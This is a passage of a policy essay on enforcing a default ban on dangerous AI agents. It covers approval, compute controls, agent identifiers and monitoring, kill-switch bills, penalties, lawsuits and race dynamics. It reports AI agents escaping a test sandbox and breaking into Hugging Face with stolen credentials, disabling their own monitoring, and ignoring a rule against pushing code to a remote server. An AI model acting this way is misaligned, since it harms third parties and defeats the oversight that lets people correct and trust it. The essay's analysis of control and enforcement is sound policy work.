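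The suspension was simple because Cruise ran every taxi and could call them all in. A developer that runs its agent on its own computers could similarly cut off every customer within minutes. But if 10,000 firms use the payroll agent, withdrawing approval the day before payday could leave many people without their salaries. The original approval should therefore require customers to keep another way of doing the job. A regulator could also start with a partial restriction, like the smaller taxi fleet, such as requiring a person to approve each of the agent's releases.

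The law needs a similar plan for verifiers. If a verifier loses its licence because its methods were poor, the agents it passed are suspect too. The law could give another verifier a few months to re-examine them, starting with those that have the most permissions.

None of this works for an open-weight model, so the regulator would have to decide once, before release, and demand stronger evidence than it would for an agent it could switch off later.

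## Enforcing the rule within a country

An approval system controls only the developers who apply to it. Others may run a forbidden agent in secret, and catching them depends largely on how much computing power they need and who supplies it. Suppose three parties break a default ban. A large developer uses an unapproved agent internally. A start-up rents chips from a cloud provider to run an agent built on an open-weight model. A man with a powerful computer at home downloads the same model, trains away its safety restrictions and tells it to break into small businesses' networks.

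### Finding out and proving it

An authority may learn of a violation from the violator, an employee, a supplier or a victim. In July it was the victim, Hugging Face, which detected and stopped the break-in by itself days before OpenAI connected the attack with its own testing, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. California already required the largest developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of evaluation that OpenAI was running.

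A default ban would need a broader duty to report, because many violations have no victim who would notice. *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reports that OpenAI told California's attorney general it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Outsiders would probably know of only a few of these incidents if OpenAI had not disclosed them.

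Proving a violation should be easier under a ban than under default permission. The prosecutor has to show that the agent was of a forbidden kind and had no approval, much as the police can charge someone for driving without a licence even if nobody was hurt. But if the definition depends on dangerous capabilities, investigators must test the agent, so they need a copy of the model and its scaffold before the violator deletes them. A large developer will have logs, emails and staff who can testify, and a start-up will at least have cloud bills, but someone running an agent at home can wipe a disk in a few minutes.

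### Points of control

An authority can act at several places between the chip factory and the victim's network, but few of them reach all three violators.

| Point of control | Large developer | Start-up renting compute | Person running a downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Yes | Only through the data centre's owner | No |
| Cloud provider | Only for capacity it rents | Yes | No, if the computer is at home |
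| Model weights | Yes, until release or theft | Only if the model is closed | No |
| Accounts and credentials | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the agent steals them |
| Agent identifiers and logs | Yes | Yes, if its suppliers insist | Only where a service demands an identifier |

Data centres are the best place to catch a large training run. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second performs about 3.1 × 10²¹ in 90 days, so a run of 10²⁶ operations in that time needs roughly 32,000 chips. Nobody can easily hide that many chips or the electricity they use. Running a finished model is much harder to spot, because one copy of a large model may need only a server or two, and a small model can run on a desktop computer.

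Cloud providers can check who rents their chips and ask large customers how they will use them. That would catch the start-up if it rented 2,000 chips from one company. It might avoid attention by renting 100 from each of 20 companies, since separate copies of an agent don't need to be in the same building. The providers would therefore have to report to an authority that could add up each customer's orders.

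Control over the weights is the strongest while it lasts, but it ends once someone downloads or steals them.

The remaining option is to cut off the accounts and credentials that an agent uses to affect other people. Banks can freeze accounts, email providers can block senders, and companies can cancel passwords. These measures can work even against someone running an agent at home, because the agent has to connect to other people's computers to do any harm. But they work poorly against an agent that is good at hacking. OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials at Hugging Face, so blocking OpenAI's own accounts there would not have kept them out.

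### Agent identifiers, monitoring and logs

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) examines three ways to find out where agents are working, what they are doing and for whom. An identifier shows other parties that they are dealing with an agent, and possibly which one. Real-time monitoring checks for bad behaviour while the agent works. Activity logs record what the agent did so that investigators can review it later.

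Suppose the payroll company's agent asks a bank to change the account that receives an employee's salary. The request could carry an identifier in its header, the part of a message that describes the sender. The identifier could point to an "agent card" listing the model, its test results, the agent's permissions, and the people responsible for it. Under a default ban, the bank could check the card against the regulator's list of approvals and refuse the request because the approval covers software fixes, not payments. If the bank instead received fraud complaints, the regulator could use the identifier to find the company running the agent and have it investigate or shut the agent down.

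Monitoring works best for clear rules, such as a spending limit or a list of forbidden tools, because the monitor has to decide immediately. It can pause a large payment until the user confirms it, as banks do when they suspect fraud. It can also track several agents together, because ten thousand agents moving money quickly at the same moment could crash a market, even though one doing so may be harmless.

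Logs help with harm that nobody recognises at first. Chan and colleagues suggest that some logs may have to be kept long after an agent has stopped, since its effects can appear later or its user may start another agent with the same memory. They also propose that both the company running an agent and the services it uses keep logs. This would be especially valuable in court, because a violator that altered its own records would also have to alter those of a service such as a bank.

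All of this is easiest when a company runs the agent for its users, because it already sees all the agent's inputs and outputs. For people who run their own agents, Chan and colleagues would rely on cloud providers and the services an agent needs. If a bank refused agents without a trusted identifier, even a hobbyist would have a reason to get one. But an agent could get round this by posing as a person on the bank's ordinary website, perhaps with forged identity documents. Identifiers will therefore do more to keep honest users within the rules than to catch criminals, although a prosecutor could use a hidden identifier as good evidence of intent.

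The Stop Rogue AI Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write standards along similar lines. Organisations would keep an inventory of agents and monitor them in real time for data theft, behaviour outside their approved limits, and prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in material that the agent reads. But NIST has no power to enforce its standards, as Mark and Scher (2025) point out in *Governing AI R&D*. The bill would bind federal agencies and contractors through the rules on how they buy and use agents, according to Representative Gottheimer's office. It could reach the large developer and the start-up if they sell to the government, but it would not reach the man at home, who does not.

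### Ordering a shutdown

An authority that finds a forbidden agent has to stop it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off some or all of its users, and shut it down completely. The Secretary of Homeland Security would also consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one ability or returning customers to an earlier version. These milder measures seem very useful for something like the payroll agent.

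After a serious incident, the Secretary could order a company to take any of these steps. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, warn its users where practicable, and confirm that it had obeyed. Officials would then check this through an audit or inspection. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and could later go to a federal appeals court, but asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order. This is sensible because a dangerous agent could do a lot of damage during an appeal.

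The kill switch bill from Representatives Lieu and Moran would let the Secretary issue an order only after determining that an incident has occurred, although *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes orders against systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The incident need not be a catastrophe, because the bill's definition includes a model that hides its actions from a monitor or interferes with a lawful shutdown. But the Secretary could not issue an order just because an agent lacks approval. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary step in earlier, when a company's actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk".

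The Kill Switch Act would also miss two of the three violators. The start-up falls below the bill's $500 million revenue threshold, and the exemption for personal, academic and non-commercial use covers the man at home. Even if the bill applied to him, he could ignore the order, and officials would have to find and seize his computer.

### How large a penalty has to be

A firm that cares only about money will comply if

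p × F > G,

where p is the chance that the authority catches and punishes it, F is the penalty and G is what it gains by breaking the rule. If an unapproved agent would bring in $500 million and the chance of punishment is 50%, the penalty has to exceed $1 billion. At a 5% chance, it has to exceed $10 billion.

New York's RAISE Act allows a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation. Even if the state caught every violator, a fine of that size would deter only firms that expected to gain less than $1 million by breaking the law. It therefore gives a large developer almost no financial reason to comply, though the law may still influence firms that fear bad publicity or want to obey.

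| Penalty | What it would take to reach $1 billion |
|---|---|
| New York: up to $1 million for a first violation | Impossible for a single first violation |
| AI Kill Switch Act: up to $2 million a day | 500 days |
| AI Kill Switch Act, for defying an emergency order: up to $20 million a day | 50 days |
| California's suit against OpenAI: $2,500 per violation for each defendant | 400,000 violations by one defendant |

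The Sanders and Casar summary proposes much heavier penalties: a "corporate death penalty" for companies and up to 20 years in prison for individuals. According to MeriTalk (2026), a company given the death penalty would have to dissolve, lose its charter and permanently stop doing business. For a company worth $800 billion, even a 0.1% chance of dissolution has an expected cost of $800 million, which is more than the $500 million gain. But a court may hesitate to destroy a company whose software runs hospitals and payrolls. If companies expect the court to hesitate, p falls and the threat deters them less than its size suggests.

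The threat of dissolution does little to deter a start-up worth $5 million that could make $500 million by breaking the rule. Prison is a better deterrent for its founders, and also for employees of large companies, who do not pay the company's fines. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk': Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act*, reports that Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill with criminal penalties for staff who disable safeguards or logging, or who knowingly deploy an unauthorised system. An engineer would then have a strong reason to refuse if a manager asked for any of these.

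Raising p is probably better than raising F without limit. *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), a review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, found much more evidence that the certainty of being caught deters people than that long sentences do. At a 95% chance of punishment, a penalty of about $526 million is enough to offset the $500 million gain, and a large developer could pay that without closing. Inspectors inside the company would help raise p that high for the large developer, but not for the other two violators.

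### Suing without an approval system

A court can also act against a company that never needed approval. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the July attack, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The attorney general's office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it said, the company had tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The suit relies on a law against unfair and fraudulent business practices and on public nuisance law, which covers conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people.

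California wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices, give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and pay penalties. OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the claims.

The suit has some advantages over the new bills. It needs no legislation, and it covers an accident during testing, which the Kill Switch Act excludes. If the court ordered OpenAI to use better test environments, the order would work much like a condition on a licence. But California filed the suit four months after the attack, and a judgment could take years. An order would also bind only OpenAI, so a rival could keep using a badly isolated sandbox.

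Much of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI itself, including the count of more than 80 incidents and a report that agents had disabled its monitoring. Fifteen states are also demanding more transparency from the company, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office. If disclosure mainly leads to lawsuits, other developers will keep fewer records. The Kill Switch Act partly addresses this by making officials consider voluntary disclosure when they set a fine. A default ban should go further by greatly reducing fines for prompt reports and penalizing concealment much more heavily.

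Another route is strict liability, under which whoever causes a harm pays for it even if they took reasonable care. American courts already apply this to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for US states, would extend it to frontier developers whose models kill at least 100 people, seriously injure or sicken 500, significantly disrupt critical infrastructure or destroy more than $1 billion of property. A developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model had acted on its own, or use a contract to make its customers cover the cost.

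Strict liability gives a developer a reason to look for dangers that no regulator has thought of. It also covers open-weight models better than most rules do. A frontier developer that releases its weights would be liable for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophe the model causes in the next five years, even through a modified copy. If the man at home used the model to shut down a power grid, the victims could sue a company with money to pay damages. The bill exempts firms that build products on other companies' models, so the start-up would not face this liability, though it could still face ordinary lawsuits.

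The July attack would probably not have triggered the bill, since nobody died and no reported damage came near $1 billion. Liability also deters a company less when the possible damage exceeds its assets. If an agent has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in damage, the expected harm is $1 billion. A developer with only $10 billion can expect to pay at most 1% of that, or $100 million, so it has a financial incentive to spend only a tenth as much on safety as the danger warrants. Khanna's bill would require extensive liability insurance before release. This would give insurers a reason to inspect the agent, although none could cover the loss of human control.

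### Why control weakens with time

These methods work best while dangerous agents need a great deal of computing power and a few companies own the models, but neither condition looks permanent. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculates from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model is about three months behind the best public closed one. The gap is wider in cybersecurity, where the research group Epoch AI puts it at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

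In early September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which took control of AISI's hardest test network. If open-weight models stay as far behind in cybersecurity as they are now, one with similar skill will appear around March or April 2027. Refusing to approve Astra would therefore have delayed public access to such skill by roughly half a year, until people could download a comparable model. That is enough time to repair a lot of software, but not to remove the danger. The regulator could also refuse open releases, but only by developers under its jurisdiction, and the best open-weight models are Chinese.

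Running a model also gets cheaper very quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If an agent's costs fell at that rate, a $1,000 run would cost about $77 after one year and $6 after two. The estimate is based on benchmarks, so the cost of a particular attack may fall faster or slower.

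*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed to train a language model from scratch to a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. Its data end in 2023, and the pace may have changed since.

| Cost of the same ability | Now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
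| One agent run, falling 13-fold a year | $1,000 | $77 | $6 |
| Training a model, halving every eight months | $100 million | $35 million | $12.5 million |

The training figures assume that the price of compute stays the same, so cheaper chips would reduce them further. At these rates, large training runs should remain visible for several years, while running an agent will soon cost very little. The Kill Switch Act's threshold is $100 million in training compute. Within about a year, a model as capable as one that just meets the threshold today would cost less to train and fall below it. The bill directs the Secretary to update its definitions annually, which would help if the updates arrived on time.

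As control over computers weakens, the authority must rely more on the resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor favour. Better passwords, faster software fixes and checks on orders of dangerous biological materials work against all three violators without anyone having to find them first. Enforcement against developers is still useful because it delays the most capable agents while others build those defences.

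### What US law allows

A default ban in the United States would face challenges in court. Mark and Scher examine the legal challenges to requiring government approval before training or releasing a model, and to imposing secrecy rules on AI research. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop the development of superintelligence, but he and Mark take the legal obstacles seriously.

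The First Amendment protects speech, and computer code can be speech. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect the algorithms that engineers write and discuss, but probably not a model's weights, which are instructions to a machine. They also expect courts to protect much of the text people produce with a model. A court might therefore see an approval system as a prior restraint, a rule that requires official permission before someone may speak.

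Such a system can survive, but it may need four safeguards: clear standards, prompt decisions, access to the courts for applicants, and a requirement that the government justify any refusal. The last safeguard is awkward for a default ban, which is meant to place the burden on the developer. The need for prompt decisions also makes it risky to leave an agent banned indefinitely when the agency misses a deadline.

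The government's best reply is that it is regulating conduct. If a court agrees that the rule does not depend on what anyone wants to express, the safeguards are not required, and the government need only show that the rule substantially serves an important interest. A ban on agents is easier to defend this way than a ban on chatbots, because breaking into a network or spending money is much less like speech than answering a question. The government might also avoid the burden of proof. In *FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990), a case about licences for sexually oriented businesses, three Supreme Court justices concluded that the city did not have to bear it.

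Making research secret would be harder. The government would have to show that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In 1979 a federal court blocked a magazine article about the design of the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. After this year's break-ins, officials have more evidence of danger than they had when Mark and Scher wrote, but hardly enough to show that publishing a paper on training methods is as dangerous as publishing the design of a hydrogen bomb.

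The President probably cannot create the ban alone. Since *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), agencies have needed clear authority from Congress to decide questions of great economic or political importance, and licensing frontier AI is surely such a question. In 2024, the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear law. If a statute merely mentioned "AI safety", a developer could argue that it did not let the agency forbid a model.

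Even with clear authority, an agency may be too slow. The White House budget office can take 90 days to review a proposed rule, the public may then have 60 days to comment, and the final review can take another 90. Those steps total 240 days, not counting the time to draft the rule and answer the comments. At its recent pace of one model every ten weeks, Anthropic would release about three more in that time. The Kill Switch Act gives officials 90 days to issue their first rules, which looks impossible through the ordinary process.

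Agencies can skip the comment period in an emergency or for another "good cause", but a court may later decide they lacked good cause. A federal judge struck down the government's mask rule for public transport partly for this reason. Mark and Scher recommend that Congress write exemptions into the statute. But the public, including small developers, would then have less chance to point out mistakes before a rule applied to them.

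### Watching private computers

Catching someone who runs a banned agent at home is as much a civil liberties problem as a technical one. As people use agents for more of their daily lives, the agents' logs might reveal more about them, including their illnesses, debts and political donations. Chan and colleagues warn that governments or companies could abuse such records, and that monitoring the customers of the few large cloud providers would amount to monitoring much of society.

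A search of home computers would also put many innocent people under suspicion. Suppose a million people run downloaded agents and 100 of them use one to commit serious crimes. If a scanner flags 90% of the criminals and 1% of everyone else, it flags 90 criminals and about 10,000 innocent people, so fewer than one in a hundred of the people the police visited would be criminals.

Defenders of monitoring can reply that it need not be so broad. A monitor can block a forbidden action without storing what the user wrote. Officials could normally see only totals, and would need an independent adjudicator's approval to learn a particular person's name. Chan and colleagues suggest prioritizing business uses and services where an agent could do the most harm, such as laboratories that handle pathogens. They also suggest that the law could encourage people to adopt identifiers for agents by having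 courts treat adopters more leniently after an accident, instead of requiring every service to turn away agents without one.

These limits would make monitoring much less intrusive, but a later government could loosen them, and the records would still attract thieves. They would also leave most home computers unmonitored, which seems right while the agents people can run at home are weaker than the best closed ones. A country could instead put its checks at the bank, the DNA supplier and the company network, where the man's agent has to make requests, and require a warrant before anyone searches his house.

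## Why firms and individuals find the rule hard to keep

Officials cannot watch every data centre and home computer, so a default ban also depends on people obeying it when nobody is checking. Many of the people who build AI would like more restraint, but fear that a rival would take advantage if they held back. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

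### Two firms and a forbidden agent

Suppose two firms each have an unapproved agent ready to sell. The table gives the value of each outcome to firm A, then to firm B.

| | B holds back | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A deploys | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back too and 4 by deploying. If B deploys, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by deploying. A therefore gets one more by deploying whatever B does, and B faces the same choice. So both deploy and get 1 each, when they would have got 3 each if both had held back.

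A penalty above 1 reverses this if the authority always enforces it. With a penalty of 1.5, A gets 2.5 by deploying and 3 by holding back if B holds back, or −0.5 and 0 if B deploys. If the authority catches only half of violators, the penalty has to exceed 2. Both firms are better off with the penalty, because both now hold back, get 3 each and never pay it. A firm can therefore sincerely ask for a ban on deployment while it is deploying agents itself.

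The table covers a single decision, but the same firms compete again with every new model. Suppose each holds back until the other deploys, then deploys in every later round. Holding back earns 3 a round, while cheating earns 4 once and 1 a round from then on. If d is the chance of another round, holding back is worth 3 / (1 − d) and cheating is worth 4 + d / (1 − d), so holding back is the better choice whenever d is above one third. That threshold is low, but the strategy only works if each firm can see whether the other has cheated, and a firm can use an agent internally for months without its rivals finding out. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) also warn in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that very rapid progress could make the race more like a single round.

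The risk of legal liability or a damaged reputation lowers the value of deploying an agent, much as a fine does. Askell and her co-authors, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, expect both risks to deter AI companies less than they deter the makers of most products. Buyers can't easily judge how safe a model is, much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it, and a disaster could cost more than the company can pay.

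A catastrophe might also harm the firms themselves. Suppose each deployment adds a 2% chance of a disaster in which each firm would lose 40. A firm that deploys then loses 0.8 on average from the added risk, and so does its rival. The firm still gains by deploying, though only 0.2 instead of 1. But if both deploy, each ends up with 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, which is worse than if neither had built the agent. If the chance of disaster were 3%, a firm's own deployment would lose it 1.2 on average, more than the 1 it gains, and it would hold back without any law. Two firms that disagree about whether the chance is 2% or 3% will therefore behave differently, even if both care about the danger. These figures exclude losses to anyone other than the two firms.

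### How close races reduce safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build AI in which each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's AI avoids disaster with probability s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

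Suppose two teams know each other's skill and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake by choosing slightly less than s − Δ, which is worth almost s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e) to the follower. Overtaking is better if s is above Δ / e, so the leader cannot choose a higher level of safety than that without losing the race.

| Leader's advantage (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety (Δ / e) | Chance of disaster |
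|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |

The model is useful for showing which way the risk moves, but these percentages are not forecasts, because nobody can measure skill or enmity on such a scale. A close race is more dangerous than one with a clear leader, and extra teams tend to make the race closer. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei says American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the present race looks close.

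*Racing to the Precipice* also finds, more surprisingly, that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other's skill. From a public ranking of models, a follower can work out how much safety it would have to give up to get ahead. An inspector's report that a rival is keeping the rule, by contrast, can reassure a firm that its own restraint is not making it lose. A default ban also sets a minimum for the safety level s. If the law required 0.95, the follower could not legally overtake by being careless, and the more skilled team would win with a 5% risk of disaster.

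### What firms can change

Askell and her co-authors accept that AI companies could race in this way, but point out that drug companies also gain from being first and do not compete by selling ever more dangerous drugs. They attribute this to regulation, lawsuits and customers, which have made an unsafe drug expensive for its maker. They name five things that make cooperation more likely. One is trust, and the other four correspond to numbers in the two-firm table: a larger shared gain from holding back (the 3), a smaller loss for a firm that holds back alone (the 0), a smaller gain from deploying alone (the 4) and a larger shared loss if everyone deploys (the 1).

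In the original table, a firm does better to deploy even if its rival is certain to hold back, so trusting the rival makes no difference. But suppose insurers and large customers refuse to deal with unapproved agents, so that deploying alone is worth only 2.5. A then does better to hold back if B does, and should hold back if it thinks the chance of that is above two thirds. If a firm that holds back alone also gets 0.5 instead of 0, perhaps because public agencies buy only approved agents, A should hold back if it thinks the chance that B will is above one half. Independent inspectors could plausibly give each firm that much confidence in the other.

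Askell and colleagues recommend joint safety research, more outside oversight, rewards for meeting safety standards and better public information about how AI development works. They also concede that being first may be worth less than companies assume, because later firms can copy the leader and avoid its mistakes. If so, the 4 is already too high and the problem is easier to solve than it seems.

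Competition law limits how far firms can coordinate without government. It exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to withhold products or fix prices, so a pact to delay agents could look like a cartel. The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei's view that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. A statutory ban largely avoids this problem because each firm obeys the law instead of making a deal with its competitors.

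### Why agents are the hard case

A company that gives up agents can still sell systems that answer questions. The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that this compromise won't last, because agents are worth more to buyers and will also be more intelligent.

The first argument is that human checks slow the work down. Suppose the payroll company's agent writes a fix in ten minutes and a programmer takes another ten to check it. Removing the programmer makes the work twice as fast. If the next model writes the fix in one minute, the job takes eleven minutes with the programmer and one without, so removing the programmer makes it eleven times as fast. The temptation to drop the check so grows as the agent improves. The human may also become the less capable of the two. Branwen's example is chess played by teams of people and computers, in which, from around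 2007, the people's mistakes increasingly decided games.

The second argument is that acting helps a system learn and think. An agent can choose which data to study, run an experiment or look something up, and it can still just answer the question when acting would not help. Branwen cites YouTube, which used to predict the next video a person would watch and switched to a system trained on the longer-term effects of its recommendations. One of the engineers said the change was the site's largest improvement from a single launch in two years.

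This argument is less convincing against Bengio's plan, because language models learned much of what they know by predicting a fixed body of text, without acting on anything. An agent's advantage in intelligence may be small for many questions, and a society worried about loss of control could reasonably give it up. The advantage in speed is harder to give up because customers notice it immediately.

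Evidence on adoption supports Branwen most clearly in software. According to Axios, Anthropic disclosed in June that Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code. Outside the company, the share of Claude conversations in which people delegated a whole task rose from 27% to 39% in eight months, according to Anthropic's Economic Index of September 2025. Not all of those conversations involved agents, but they show the same preference for delegating work. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the simplest reason companies make agents, which is that users want them.

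Elsewhere, adoption was slower. In McKinsey's *The State of AI in 2025*, 23% of respondents said their organisations were expanding the use of agents somewhere in the business, but no more than 10% said so for any one function, such as marketing or finance. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that organisations will take time to change. It also suggests that many firms could keep a default ban today without giving up much. AI developers are the exception because they rely on agents to build their next models, so a ban that covered internal use would slow their research as well as their sales.

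### One exception is enough

A rule against dangerous agents can fail even if nearly everyone keeps it. Suppose twenty laboratories could build a forbidden agent, and each has a 5% chance of doing so. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all twenty refrain is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one breaks the rule is about 64%. With a hundred laboratories, it would be over 99%. To keep the overall risk at 5% with twenty laboratories, each one's chance of breaking the rule would have to be only about 0.25%.

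If twenty well-meaning groups each estimate whether an agent is safe, the group that acts first will probably be the one that most underestimates the danger. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. Official approval helps even if the regulator is no wiser than the laboratories. If each of the twenty groups independently had a 5% chance of judging a dangerous agent safe, there would be a 64% chance that at least one of them would do so. A single regulator with the same error rate would approve the agent only 5% of the time. But if the regulator mistakenly refused a good agent, nobody could use it.

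The 64% is too high if the laboratories share information, because they will tend to make the same mistakes. If all twenty always reached the same conclusion, the figure would be 5%. Publishing evidence of danger could therefore reduce the risk even without enforcement, as long as the most optimistic group reads and believes it.

Some of researchers' reasons for building agents have little to do with profit. *LLMs as a planning overhang*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that people will build agents despite the danger because machine-learning researchers love making things. The post also suggests it might be safer to build agents early, before the language models that could plan for them become too capable. If that is wrong, acting on it would make the problem worse, and researchers who already want to build agents have a motive to believe it.

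Others keep developing AI despite their own fears. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it may kill everyone before 2030, according to WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz quotes the writer Ruxandra Teslo as saying that some people in the industry want an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop on their own. An engineer who resigns gives up a salary and probably barely delays the project, since the company can hire someone else.

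Open-source developers rarely see themselves as deploying anything. One person improves a scaffold's memory, another fine-tunes a model and a third writes instructions for connecting the two. Each contribution may be lawful and useful, but together they produce an agent the rule forbids. The culture also favours sharing. Willison (2026) notes that an open letter this summer appealed to a long tradition of building on other people's technology. Anthropic did not sign the letter, but three days later it published its own position on open-weight models and maintained that it had never advocated banning them.

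The tedium of checking an agent's work gives users an even more ordinary reason to break the rule. Suppose the bicycle-shop owner spends two minutes checking each of forty letters a week, and the agent makes a serious mistake in one letter out of 1,000. She will find one mistake about every 25 weeks, after 33 hours of reading. If a mistake costs her $200, checking saves her about $6 an hour, which gives her a sensible reason to turn the approvals off, though that figure leaves out the harm to the customer who receives the threatening letter.

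Written instructions to an agent are a poor substitute for the user's attention. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* describes daily work with coding agents under a file of rules. One agent twice sent code to a remote server, despite a rule in capital letters forbidding it. Software that blocked the action would have worked better. Agent makers could help by making narrow permissions the default, since many users never change the settings.

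### Promises that firms kept or weakened

Companies have sometimes delayed a release or paused training when no law required it. In February 2025, Anthropic's safety staff warned that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons. The company was completing a funding round that valued it at more than $61 billion, but Amodei delayed the release for further tests. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, says that after almost a week the staff concluded that the model was less powerful than they had feared. This year OpenAI paused some of its training after the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios.

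Longer commitments have lasted less well. OpenAI's safety framework of April 2025 lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models, but *Time* reported in February 2026 that the company had dropped this pledge, partly because competitors were pressing ahead. A company loses little from a week's delay, but an open-ended pause could leave it with the 0 in the two-firm table.

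In June, Anthropic called for a way to pause AI development worldwide, and offered to slow down only if its rivals did the same. Tech Trenches dismissed the offer as "a pledge that never has to be kept". That is a little unfair, because a conditional promise is a sensible response to a prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic has also argued that a pause by one laboratory would change which laboratory was ahead without creating the wider public discussion that is missing. But a conditional promise achieves little until somebody can check whether the condition has been met.

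Employees asked for the means to do that on 28 July, in a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,224 signatures the next day and more than 1,300 by 4 August, according to *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), from Josh Gottheimer's office. The signers ask the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI research. Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026) that they do not ask anyone to slow down yet. As a result, the statement was easier to sign and commits the companies to very little.

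About 4% of the staff at the companies Mowshowitz counted signed the statement, and fewer than 2% at Google and its laboratory DeepMind. Many of the signers were senior, including OpenAI's chief scientist. The percentages are weak evidence of what the other employees think, because some may not have seen the statement and others may have feared for their jobs.

### Six weeks' delay

Amodei's first essay on pacing followed on 12 September. It proposed outside evaluators in every frontier company, then coordination among companies in democracies, then agreements with other governments. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same and postponed the company's stock-market listing until 2027, citing safety concerns.

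Mowshowitz thinks the companies have only partly kept the promise about evaluators, because giving them employee-like access exposes commercial secrets. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that access still depends on company policy, and that METR's researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic for the November report, which Anthropic then redacted.

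In the second essay, on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

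In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) uses a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project to estimate how much time these measures would gain. The figures are medians, and the waiting-period figures assume that developers apply a waiting period to every new model.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Pretraining starts six weeks late | 2 to 3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive |
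| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks before AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks before it automates nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months for the same two milestones |

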